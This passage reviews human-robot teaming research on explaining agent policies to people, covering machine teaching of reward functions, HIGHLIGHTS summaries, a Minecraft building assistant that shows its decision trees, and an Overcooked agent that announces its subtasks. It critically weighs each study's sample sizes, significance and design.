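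In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) therefore chose examples by simulating the learner. Their software samples reward weights the learner might believe and works out the route each would lead her to expect. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most weights. After the taxi's first detour, a learner who thinks mud carries a penalty of 10 will expect a four-step detour as well, so showing the taxi drive through the mud teaches her a lot.

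The researchers assigned 216 people to four groups. Half saw examples chosen in the new way, and half saw examples chosen in the old way. Within each half, some learned about the features gradually, starting with two at a time, and others learned about them all together. The researchers excluded four people with very low scores.

| How the software chose examples | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct |
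|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Likely expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| One-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| One-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |

Choosing examples based on what people probably expected the robot to do had no significant effect overall. Scores rose from 37% to 44% on hard tests and fell from 90% to 83% on easy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first examples were too surprising for some people.

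In the table, only the group that had to learn about every feature at once did worse on easy tests. People who saw surprising examples but met the features gradually did as well as any other group on easy tests and had the highest average on hard ones, though they reported the most mental effort. Their total score was five percentage points higher than that of the other group with surprising examples, but only one or two points higher than those of the groups with the old kind of examples. Total scores did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the results justify testing the combination again but are not evidence that it works.

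### Checking what the learner has understood

Both experiments fixed the examples in advance, so a person who misunderstood the first example still went on to the second. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests and corrections. Its software tracks the learner's likely beliefs with a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about the weights she has in mind, each with a probability.

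When the taxi takes its two-step detour, guesses that put the penalty for mud above 2 keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Guesses below 2 lose probability, and lose more the further below 2 they are, but they do not drop to zero, because the learner may not have understood what the detour implies. If she then answers a test by sending the taxi through a mud square to save two steps, the software shifts probability back towards the guesses below 2. If her answers conflict badly with everything the software has assumed, it resets the filter.

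A lesson covers a few related facts, such as the upper and lower limits on the penalty for crossing mud. After the demonstrations, the learner has to predict the robot's route on a map that looks different and contains distractions. If she gets it wrong, the software shows her the right answer next to hers, gives a simple demonstration of the fact she missed and tests her again. If she fails that test too, the software keeps testing and correcting her, without more demonstrations, until she succeeds, and then moves on to the next lesson.

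The researchers recruited 206 people and kept 68 in each of three groups. One group only watched demonstrations. A second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer when they answered wrong. The third got the full procedure. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every group the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for the taxi and 22 for the skateboard.

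The experiment scored predictions by regret, the number of points by which a participant's route falls short of the best one. Mean regret was 0.42 for people who only watched, 0.29 for those who also took tests and 0.24 for those who got the full procedure. The full procedure reduced regret by 43% compared with watching alone, a significant difference (p = 0.027). Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard task. The group that watched and took tests did not differ significantly from either of the others. So the experiment supports teaching people with tests and corrections, but it does not show that the extra demonstrations, or the model used to choose them, add anything to telling people the right answer.

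People who got the full procedure did not feel they understood the robot better than the other groups did. On the skateboard task, several people who took tests without follow-up demonstrations asked for more examples. This group also rated the teaching less usable than people who took no tests did, so a designer who relied on ratings would probably have removed the tests.

All three papers score a predicted route by the points it earns, so a participant could draw a different route from the robot's and still get full marks if the two were equally good. That is lenient for people who share a floor with the robot, because a warehouse worker needs to know which aisle it will use even when both are equally fast. Participants also knew from the start which features counted, whereas the co-worker at the warehouse junction did not know that weight mattered. Demonstrations would not help her much,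 however they were chosen, if she never thought to look at the height of the stack.

When a robot teaches several people at once, it also has to choose one demonstration for learners who have understood different things. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to groups by combining estimates of what each member knows.

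### Learning from wrong answers

School mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a mistaken solution and ask them to explain and correct it. Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), applied this method to the taxi and skateboard tasks. It used Lee and colleagues' middle procedure, in which learners take tests and see the right answer after a mistake.

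Thirty-nine people took part, in three groups. The 14 in the control group predicted the robot's route in each practice test. Another 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then drew and explained the right one. Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes that many of Lee and colleagues' participants had made, such as cutting through mud that the taxi would avoid. Everyone took a final test straight away, and 30 people returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

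Narayan found that neither writing explanations nor studying errors had a significant effect on either test, measured by correct routes or by total regret. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they felt each practice test had helped or in how taxing they found the task.

Narayan nonetheless concludes that the two methods improve retention. Between the first test and the second, the average number of correct routes rose in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. But the differences were not significant for either correct routes (p = 0.590) or regret (p = 0.234), so the apparent improvement in retention could easily be due to chance. The group that explained its own predictions had the largest drop in regret, but it had also lost 5 of its 13 members by the second test. If the people who dropped out were those who found the task hardest, their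 absence could have affected the comparison.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40. The delayed test is still a worthwhile addition. Lee and colleagues tested people only at the end of the teaching session, but a co-worker has to remember a robot's policy on later days.

### Learners who copy instead of inferring

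All these methods assume that a learner infers the robot's reward function and then plans with it, as the taxi's co-worker did. A learner might instead look for the most similar example and expect the robot to do the same. On the map with two mud squares and a four-step detour, the most similar example is the one in which the taxi did not take a four-step detour, so this learner would predict that it drives through the mud. Someone who had worked out the penalty for mud would correctly predict that it takes the detour.

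Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested whether people learn an agent's policy by inferring its rewards or by imitating its choices. They showed 147 people examples of a simulated agent's choices, which software had selected to suit one kind of learner or the other, and asked them to predict nine more. Some people saw an agent moving around a grid of coloured tiles. Others saw one choosing drugs for simulated HIV patients, with the disease disguised and six blood measurements shown as bar charts.

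In the drug task, 78% of people described imitating similar cases, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. Examples selected for imitators raised accuracy from 33% to 45%; random guessing would give 25%. This is good evidence that a teaching method can fail because it assumes the wrong kind of learner. Most people don't know what raises or lowers a blood measurement, so they could not have planned with a reward function even if they had inferred one.

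On the grid, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described imitating, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Accuracy was 37% or 38% whichever examples people saw. But those who described inferring rewards predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. Since people chose their own way of reasoning, those who inferred rewards may have been more able or more careful to begin with. Some participants also considered irrelevant factors, such as how close the agent was to the centre of the screen, even though they had been told that only colour mattered.

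Comments in the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues suggest that people can change how they reason. More comments described weighing rewards than copying, and comments about weighing rewards were far more common in the study with five examples per world than in the one with two or three. Of the 15 people who commented more than once, four seemed to switch approach between tasks. Telling people which features earned or lost points may also have encouraged them to think about rewards.

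Narayan collected better data on this, because two of the three groups had to explain their reasoning. Two coders sorted 363 explanations into five kinds: inferring rewards, imitating, restating the task, expressing confidence or confusion, and other. They agreed on 78% of the explanations that both had coded. Inferring rewards was the most common kind, and the main one for 15 of the 25 people who wrote explanations. Only two people mainly imitated. Narayan's examples of imitation include "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

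On average, the 15 people who mainly inferred rewards predicted the robot better than most of the others. The thesis reports no statistical test of this difference, and the other categories contained four, three, two and one people, so the result describes only this sample. It agrees with Lage and colleagues' grid result. The thesis takes the explanations as support for assuming that people infer rewards. That assumption is reasonable for small grids with a few stated features, but Lage and colleagues' drug task shows that it does not hold everywhere.

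A robot could accommodate both kinds of learner by showing examples close to the situations its co-workers will meet. An imitator would then have a relevant example to copy. She would still not know what to expect in a situation unlike any of the examples, where someone who had inferred the weights could work out what the robot would do.

### Summaries made of important moments

Another way to choose demonstrations needs no theory of how people learn. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments at which the agent's decision matters most. They define the importance of a state $s$ as

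$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy. A state is therefore important if the worst action would cost far more than the best. The algorithm runs many simulations, keeps the most important states and shows each with the moments just before and after it. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids filling the summary with near-identical scenes.

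Choosing states by importance picks different moments than Lee and colleagues' method does. When the taxi meets a mud square with a two-step detour, a wrong move loses only a point or two, so the state has low importance even though it puts a limit on $c$. If a wrong turn elsewhere would send the taxi off a loading dock and lose 50 points, the summary will show the taxi avoiding the edge. That would help a co-worker who wants to know whether the taxi is safe, but not one who wants to know which way it will go round the mud.

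Amir and Amir tested the first kind of knowledge. Participants watched clips of two computer players in a Pac-Man game and chose which should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. In an experiment with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with clips of important moments as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading because the best player seemed to take risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, more varied clips helped when the two players were close in skill.

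These experiments tested how well people could judge an agent's ability, not whether they could predict its next move. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment's medium-difficulty comparison, for instance, they chose more accurately after seeing important moments than after seeing random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may not realise what it has left out.

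The importance formula also relies on the agent's own estimates of reward. A badly trained robot that does not recognize an edge as dangerous would give that state low importance and leave it out of the summary, even though a co-worker most needs a warning there. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises another objection, that two agents can behave alike in their most important states and still differ greatly in overall ability. It proposes showing moments when the two agents disagree. Lee and colleagues do something similar when they choose a demonstration that contradicts the route a learner expects.

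Researchers have since tried to cover situations that ordinary runs miss. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that steers an agent into states it did not meet in training and records what it does next. This could supply the missing examples for the inspection robot that had never met a person, if its engineers had a realistic simulation of people. Others have returned to modelling the viewer. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) selects examples with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to each reward function that could explain the behaviour.

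For teams of robots, separate diagrams of each robot's most likely sequence can mislead, because the individual sequences may not fit together into anything the team would do. Boggess and colleagues (2025) compared these diagrams with a summary of the whole team's tasks. Twenty people used both and answered questions about coordination better with the team summary.

A robot's policy may change after people have learned it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants give feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls among lava tiles, then assess its updated policy from demonstrations chosen in different ways. A co-worker who has learned the old policy well may be worse off after an update than a newcomer, because she will trust predictions that no longer hold.

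However the demonstrations are chosen, viewers have to find the pattern themselves. Some participants in the comparison by Admoni and colleagues said they preferred a written summary to video highlights for this reason, although people who read the summary were no better at recognising the agent than people who watched the video. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares showing with telling when a real robot arm needs help from a person. The arm either asks for demonstrations without comment, first acts out what it has learned, or names the feature it is unsure about. The researchers expect naming the feature to produce more useful demonstrations than acting out the policy. The warehouse robot could demonstrate its route all morning with stacks of different heights, and its co-worker might still think height was what mattered, whereas one sentence about 40 kilograms would tell her the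 rule.

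## A building assistant in Minecraft that shows its decision rules

People don't have to infer a stated rule from demonstrations, but they still have to read it, and a teammate in the middle of a job may have little time for that. The people who predicted a taxi's route or a rescue robot's next action had no other task. Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments with the same simulated robot, one to measure how well people understood it and the other how quickly they finished a job with it. Explanations improved understanding in the first experiment, but in the second they helped some people and slowed others down.

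### The house and the assistant

Both experiments used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build with blocks. A person and a software assistant had to build a four-level house as quickly as possible. The house needed 89 objects, including two kinds of plank, two kinds of stone, and stairs, doors, fences and gates. (The list in the paper's supplement, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming Supplmentary*, adds up to 87.) Only the person could build. The assistant chopped wood, mined stone, crafted planks and tools, and left its surplus in a shared chest. The person could gather materials too, so the pair could waste time by both chopping wood when they were short of stone. They couldn't chat, but the person's screen always included a live view from the assistant's position.

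Paleja and colleagues wrote the assistant's policy by hand as decision trees. One tree guesses what the person is doing from the state $s$, and a second tree uses that guess to choose an action:

$$h = g(s), \qquad a = f_k(s, h).$$

Here $h$ is the guess, such as "Human is Building", and $a$ is the action. The second tree changes as the house goes up, so $k$ runs from 1 to 5, and a separate rule of thumb determines when it changes. Every tree has two layers of tests and four endpoints. An invented tree of the same size might work like this:

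| First test | Second test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 pieces of wood in the chest | The person is chopping wood | Mine cobblestone |
| Fewer than 5 pieces of wood in the chest | The person is doing something else | Chop birch wood |
| 5 or more pieces | The assistant has a pickaxe | Mine andesite |
| 5 or more pieces | The assistant has no pickaxe | Craft a pickaxe |

The experiments compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one gave a status explanation with the current values of $h$ and $a$ as short phrases, and one showed the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. If a builder needs cobblestone and the status message reads "Chop Birch Wood", she learns that no cobblestone is coming yet. She can also work out from the tree that the assistant would mine some if she chopped the wood herself.

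### Questions during a pause

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, in random order. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered multiple-choice questions about what was going on. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, involves hiding the screen during each pause. It tests what people know at that moment, whereas a questionnaire at the end would test how well informed they felt. But interruptions can distract people and make them perform worse, so Paleja and colleagues used the method only with spectators.

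| Level of situation awareness | Example of a question | Improvement over no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | None with either display |
| 2. Comprehension | Does the assistant consider the wood in the chest when it makes a decision? | Status (p < 0.05) and tree (p < 0.001) |
| 3. Projection | What could you do to make the assistant chop wood? | Tree only (p < 0.05) |

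Paleja and colleagues think the explanations did not improve perception because the live views already showed people what was happening. The choice of questions probably mattered too, since ten of the twelve perception questions in the supplement are about how much wood or stone is in a certain place, which a status message doesn't show.

The comprehension questions favoured the tree for a similar reason. All 17 are true-or-false questions about which actions the assistant can currently take or which facts it uses to decide. The tree contains the answers, so a spectator could do well by remembering it for a few seconds. People scored higher with the tree than with status messages (p < 0.05).

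Projection questions take more reasoning. In one, the chest holds ten pieces of wood, and the player chooses what she would do to get the assistant to chop more. The choices include mining stone, building, crafting, and saying that nothing she does will make a difference. For the invented tree above, the last of these would be correct, because the assistant never chops wood when the chest holds five pieces or more. Only one of the six projection questions is about what the assistant will do next. The other five are about how to get it to take a particular action, so they test whether a person could steer the assistant as well as predict its behaviour.

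The improvement in projection was modest. The reported statistics imply that the choice of display accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores, after allowing for differences between people. This is still good evidence that a policy explanation can help people predict a robot in a way that a status explanation may not. However, the tree covers only the current phase of the build, so a spectator who has mastered it may be wrong as soon as the assistant switches to the next tree.

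The spectators also had an easier job than a teammate would. They had nothing to build, the pauses came at regular intervals, and after the first pause they knew what kind of questions to expect.

### Building with the assistant

The second experiment had 30 participants, aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each took a tutorial and built the whole house alone while the assistant stood still. They then built it three more times with the assistant's help, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different assistants, but all three had the same policy. Half the participants saw explanations only of the assistant's actions, while the rest also saw explanations of its guess about what they were doing.

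Solo build times fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, then analysed the groups separately.

Novices finished the house significantly sooner with status messages than with no explanation (p < 0.05). With the tree, they were significantly slower than with status messages (p < 0.05) and no faster than with no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. The reported statistic for this result, which seems to combine both kinds of explanation, corresponds to p ≈ 0.044. Experts who also saw the assistant's guess about them took significantly longer than those who saw only its own rules, but seeing the guess made no significant difference for novices.

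Paleja and colleagues chart these results as differences from the builds without explanations and do not give the build times in minutes. A later thesis that reports both experiments again, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023), does not give them either, so it is hard to judge whether the explanations slowed experts by a few seconds or several minutes.

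Showing the tree did not help either group build faster, but it earned the assistant the best ratings. With both groups combined, participants felt closer to the assistant when it showed its tree than when it explained nothing, and they rated it as more intelligent and a better partner. Among participants who saw only the rules for the assistant's own actions, the tree also raised trust.

### What looking costs

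Paleja and colleagues explain the results by the cost of paying attention. While a builder reads the display, she isn't building, so an explanation pays off only if it saves more time than it takes to read. If she looks at it $n$ times for $r$ seconds, and thereby avoids $m$ wasted trips of $w$ seconds each, her total time changes by

$$\Delta T = nr - mw.$$

Suppose she looks 60 times and each wasted trip takes 20 seconds. A status message takes one second to read and a decision tree takes two. A novice avoids five wasted trips, while an expert would have made only one.

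| Display | Time spent looking | Effect on the novice | Effect on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 60 seconds | Saves 40 seconds | Loses 40 seconds |
| Tree | 120 seconds | Loses 20 seconds | Loses 100 seconds |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the experiment, but other numbers would just as easily produce a different one. The experiment recorded only total build times, so we can't use it to estimate the time lost and the time saved separately.

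Experts were slower when they also saw the assistant's guess about what they were doing, which gives some support to the attention account. A builder already knows what she is doing, so seeing the guess helps her only when it is wrong. But the 17 experts were divided between two groups, and a difference in skill between the groups could have contributed to the result.

The participants' workload reports do not support the account. Their answers to the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, did not differ significantly between displays. This is weak evidence against the account, because a person can lose time to a display without finding it tiring. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported less mental demand with explanations than without them in all three formats tested, and less effort in two of the three.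 However, their task involved Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next, and they had no moving teammate to keep up with.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested a display that showed only the agent's guess. In its game, a person walks to one of several work stations, and an agent has to infer which one to bring the right tool. Some people could see which stations the agent still considered possible, either all the time or at the press of a button. Among 279 people, the display had no significant effect on the number of steps taken (p = 0.965) or the time (p = 0.928), and it did not add to their workload. So such a display need not slow people down. But the game advanced in discrete moves on a grid, so glancing at the display probably interfered less with play than it did in Minecraft.

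A simpler possible explanation for why the tree did not help novices is that they ignored it. They were no faster with it than with no explanation, as one would expect if they never looked at it. They had passed a short test on reading decision trees, so most could presumably have understood it if they had tried. Paleja and colleagues did not question players about the assistant during the second experiment, to avoid interrupting them, and assumed that each display would give them the same awareness it had given spectators. If the novices did not read the tree, it could not have changed their mental model, and the results are weak evidence about how much a better mental model helps.

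Experts may have lost time using the explanations as well as reading them. A player who learns that the assistant mines stone whenever she chops wood might chop wood to make it mine, when continuing to build would have been faster. Recording where players looked and what they did next could distinguish these possibilities.

### Who counted as an expert

Paleja and colleagues divided the participants after looking at the data, which gave them some freedom to choose a division that showed a pattern. But they based the division on the solo builds, which took place before anyone saw an explanation, so the explanations can't have affected who counted as an expert. The two effects also ran in opposite directions, so the difference between the groups isn't just due to one group being too small to show the effect seen in the other.

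Practice is a more serious problem. Everyone built the same house four times and probably got faster, especially the novices, who had the most room to improve. Random ordering evens this out in a large sample, but 13 people can't be divided equally among the six possible orders of three displays. If more novices happened to use the status display in their last game than in their first, it would look better than it was. The researchers could have reduced such problems by recruiting fast and slow builders separately and balancing the orders within each group.

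The labels are also misleading. The "novices" were experienced players who built more slowly than the others, and nobody in either group was an expert on the assistant. A warehouse worker with twenty years of experience may know nothing about the policy of a robot that arrived that morning, and might gain a lot from an explanation of its 40-kilogram rule. According to the attention account, how much an explanation helps depends on how many mistakes it would prevent, and speed at the task is only a rough guide to that.

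Two studies partly support treating experts and novices differently. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested mostly experienced gamers with a learned policy and found a non-significant trend towards lower scores with explanations. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of remote robot supervision, novices relied on explicit cues, while experts preferred to decide for themselves when to intervene. Experts also waited longer before stepping in, which gave the robot time to recover. The study recommends structured guidance for novices and fewer interruptions for experts, but it did not test explanations.

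*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) creates experts and novices by giving some people more visual information about the task than others, instead of sorting people afterward. Both groups then respond to the same request for help from a robot. This design would also suit studies of policy explanations. An experimenter could teach the assistant's rules to half the players in advance and see whether the display then slows those players down.

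### Rules that nobody wrote

The Minecraft assistant was unusually easy to explain because the decision trees on display were its actual policy and each endpoint led to exactly one action. A robot controlled by a neural network has no such tree, and a tree trained to imitate the network, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, may describe it incorrectly.

The software can also learn a tree directly. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to produce a decision tree for a partner in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two players make soup. After the software removed redundant branches, the trees for the two kitchens had only two and three endpoints, fewer than the trees in Minecraft. But each endpoint gave a probability for each of several actions, because trees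 with one fixed action per endpoint performed worse in training. If an endpoint gives a 70% chance of fetching an onion and a 30% chance of fetching a dish, even someone who reads the tree correctly and predicts the onion will be wrong three times in ten.

The learned trees also scored lower than neural networks when paired with simulated teammates, averaging 315 points compared with 403 in one kitchen, and 171 compared with 295 in the other. In the second kitchen, a simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients scored 408.

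Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups, and played four games in each kitchen. One group could study the partner's tree between games, while another played with the same partner but never saw its tree. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the score. Unlike the Minecraft players, people who read the tree between games lost no playing time to it, so the tree should have helped if attention were the only obstacle. But a study with ten people per group can detect only large effects, and understanding a partner that plays badly may not help much.

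A third group, who could edit the tree between games, improved significantly over the four games in the second kitchen. People familiar with decision trees also improved more than others in that kitchen. According to Paleja's thesis, people with gaming experience were better at creating effective partners. So gaming experience, which was associated with a loss in the Minecraft experiment, was an advantage when people had time to study the rules and could change them.

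The hand-written policy in Minecraft probably makes explanations look more helpful for understanding than they would be with a learned policy, but it may make them look less helpful for team performance. Paleja and colleagues used a pilot study with 30 people to tune the assistant to be highly collaborative. Such an assistant seldom surprises an experienced player, so explanations have few mistaken expectations to correct. A learned policy that behaves oddly would give them more to correct, and even experts might then gain more time from explanations than they lost.

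*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool that lets people review a Minecraft game and analyse how their AI teammate behaved. A builder who studies the assistant's rules after the game loses no building time, but if the assistant works like the one in the house experiment, she will have to remember five decision trees when she plays again.

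## A cooking partner in Overcooked that announces its next step

The status messages in the Minecraft experiment described hand-written rules, and slower builders finished sooner with the messages. A learned policy seldom has steps that anyone can name, so it is harder to tell a partner what the policy is doing. Fernandes and Sardinha used a learned policy with named steps built into it, and had the software announce those steps in writing or aloud. The announcements did not improve team scores, and people who heard them aloud felt less of a bond with the agent than people who played with a silent agent.

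### A policy that chooses ten times a second

The agent, called HA² (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents), plays the soup-making game Overcooked, in which each soup served earns the team 20 points. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, divided its policy between two neural networks. The Manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as taking a dish from the dispenser, putting an onion in a pot or serving soup. The Worker then picks a single movement that helps to complete it. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes at timestep $t$, the subtask $z_t$ and the movement $a_t$ come from

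$$z_t \sim \pi_H(z \mid o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_W(a \mid o_t, z_t).$$

Every movement therefore follows from a subtask that a cook would recognise, and the software can report that subtask without a second model to interpret its behaviour.

The Manager chooses again at every timestep, even when the Worker is halfway to the dish dispenser. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that this made training more efficient and improved the agent's play. Fernandes and Sardinha ran the game at ten timesteps a second and left each written message on the screen for four seconds, so the Manager made 40 choices while each message was displayed. If the Manager had a 98% chance of repeating its previous choice each time, the probability of it doing so 40 times in a row would be $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. Some changes are harmless because the agent has finished the subtask, but others would make the message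 on the screen out of date.

### When to speak

In a pilot with eight graduate students, Fernandes and Sardinha announced the Manager's choice continuously. The students struggled to understand the messages, let alone react to them, and concentrated on the game instead. The choice often changed even while the agent was working steadily, and many of these changes did not matter to a partner.

In the final system, a message appears only when one of four triggers applies.

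| Trigger | When it applies | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or one square from its path | "Excuse me, I want to..." |
| Critical path | The subtask is essential to progress, such as adding the last onion a soup needs | "I'll..." |
| Distance | The agent has travelled a set number of squares since its last message | "I'm going to..." |
| Subtask change | The Manager has switched to a different subtask | "Now I'll..." |

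The system waits at least six seconds between messages, so it announces at most about 14 of the 800 choices in an 80-second game.

This solved the problem of too many messages, but it did not make the choices last longer. The six-second gap can even do harm, because if the agent announces that it will fetch a dish and the Manager switches to onions a second later, the system can't correct the announcement for another five seconds. The subtask-change trigger also fires more often when the Manager keeps switching, so the system probably makes too many of its announcements when the choice is least likely to last.

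### Scores and bond

The 38 participants came from a university community and played four games over the web. The game's kitchen had a counter in the middle, which players could walk around or pass ingredients across. Fourteen people played without explanations, 14 saw them as text, and 10 heard the same words from a synthetic voice.

| Average | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
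| Improvement per game | 4.6 points | 8.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Bond with the agent, out of 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Overall, people who received explanations scored 114, about half a soup less than those who didn't (p = 0.136). They improved by 9.3 points per game, compared with 4.6 for those who didn't receive them (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent without raising their best scores.

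If the scores are averages over the four games and people improved steadily, those who got explanations went from about 100 points to 128, while those who didn't went from about 118 to 132. The explanations may have hindered people at first, and their faster improvement may have been catching up. Neither difference was significant, so chance could also explain both.

Because the researchers compared the groups on 13 questionnaire scales, they lowered the threshold for significance to 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. Only the bond rating met it (p = 0.003). People who heard the agent rated the bond significantly lower than people who read its messages (p = 0.017) or received none (p < 0.001), and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. In Minecraft, by contrast, people had felt closer to the assistant when it showed them its rules.

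### Reports, predictions and commitments

Fernandes and Sardinha blame the mismatch between what the agent announces and how its policy works. "I'll get a dish" correctly reports the Manager's current choice, which may change a tenth of a second later, but a partner takes it as a promise about the next few seconds and plans around it. One player noticed the agent announcing that "it was going to do A and then did B or C", and began to pay attention to what it did instead of what it said. They argue that speech makes this worse because players can't overlook it, and because someone who keeps announcing their intentions seems to invite others to rely on them.

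A sentence about getting a dish can do three different jobs.

| Job | Example | What makes it good | If the agent does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "My current choice is to get a dish" | The Manager has chosen that subtask | The report was still true |
| Prediction | "I will probably get a dish" | The agent usually does so in this situation | The partner is surprised |
| Commitment | "Leave the dish to me" | The agent keeps to the subtask, or warns its partner if it can't | The partner feels let down |

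Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish the last two by what people expect. If a friend who always drinks beer orders something else, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint, because your expectation was only descriptive. If he keeps his seat on the subway while an older passenger stands, you may feel entitled to object, because your expectation was normative. Fernandez Castro and colleagues argue that a robot that makes commitments must also confirm them as it acts and repair them when it fails. For example, a robot museum guide that has left a visitor behind should notice, apologise and slow down.

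The Overcooked agent could only announce a subtask, and the designers made this limitation worse by adding the word "I'll" to its message templates. The Manager outputs only a present choice. The messages accurately reported which subtask the agent had chosen, but they also implied that it would follow through, which the policy did not guarantee. Wording such as "Heading for a dish" would have implied less about the future.

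### Other reasons people might dislike the voice

There is little direct evidence for this account. Fernandes and Sardinha do not report how often the agent abandoned a subtask it had announced, so nobody can check whether people felt less of a bond when this happened more often. The player who noticed A turning into B was in the text group, where bond ratings were not significantly lower. The three players they quote from the audio group had other complaints. One felt that the agent kept blocking the way, another couldn't tell it to act differently, and the third wanted it to notice people's mistakes. A voice may lead people to expect a conversation, and they might resent an agent that speaks but can't respond to what they say, even if it always did what it announced.

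Text and audio also differed in whether people noticed the explanations. Several people in the text group overlooked the messages at the bottom of the screen until the later games. One noticed them only in the last game, which was also that player's best. If the written messages had appeared beside the agent, they might have lowered the bond just as much. Fernandes and Sardinha rule out mental overload because reported workload did not differ between text and audio, but with groups of 14 and 10, a real difference could easily go undetected. A repetitive voice can also annoy people without making the game harder, and the quality of the voice varied with the player's browser.

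The small size of the audio group is also a concern. The researchers recruited 41 people and assigned them in blocks of six, two to each group, so no group could have more than 14. The other two groups ended with 14 each, so if the assignment worked as described, all three people the researchers excluded must have come from the audio group. Losing three of its 13 members could have moved that group's average bond rating in either direction.

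The study could reliably detect only differences in scores of at least 0.86 standard deviations, and the observed difference was 0.51. Its null results therefore do not rule out moderate benefits or harms, especially for people unlike these players, most of whom were experienced gamers. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. In a shorter version published in May 2026, Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant differences on the same questionnaires, so the bond result comes from a later analysis of the same people and needs to be replicated with new participants.

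Earlier work gives the account some support. After playing without any announcements, 71 people rated the original HA² agents as more understandable and more cooperative than rival agents. The HA² agents also chose a subtask at every timestep, so frequent switching alone does not make people dislike an agent. The comparison is imperfect because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained their Managers with varied or human-like partners, whereas Fernandes and Sardinha trained theirs with a copy of itself and let each copy see the other's current subtask, which software cannot read directly from a human. That may have produced a worse partner, but it cannot explain the difference between the three groups, which all played with the same agent.

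Speech also seems to raise people's expectations of a robot. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Perceived Robot Capability*, showed 186 people videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal. People rated its physical abilities at 4.7 out of 7 when it spoke and 4.3 when it didn't, though its movements were the same. When the robot succeeded, it got higher ratings if it had chatted about basketball (5.6) than if it had given warnings such as "Be careful" (5.2). When it dropped the meal, the ratings were slightly lower with chat (3.9) than with warnings (4.1). Some viewers said the warnings had shown them the robot's limits. The Overcooked messages are more like the warnings than the chat, so these results suggest people would be less disappointed than Fernandes and Sardinha found.

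Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested an Overcooked partner that used a planning algorithm and showed its intentions in writing to half of the 60 participants. Those participants trusted the agent more (p = 0.028) and felt that it contributed more (p = 0.019), but they did not score higher or rate their working alliance with it differently. The announcements did no measurable harm, but the study can't show whether that was because the agent had a plan to announce or because it never spoke aloud.

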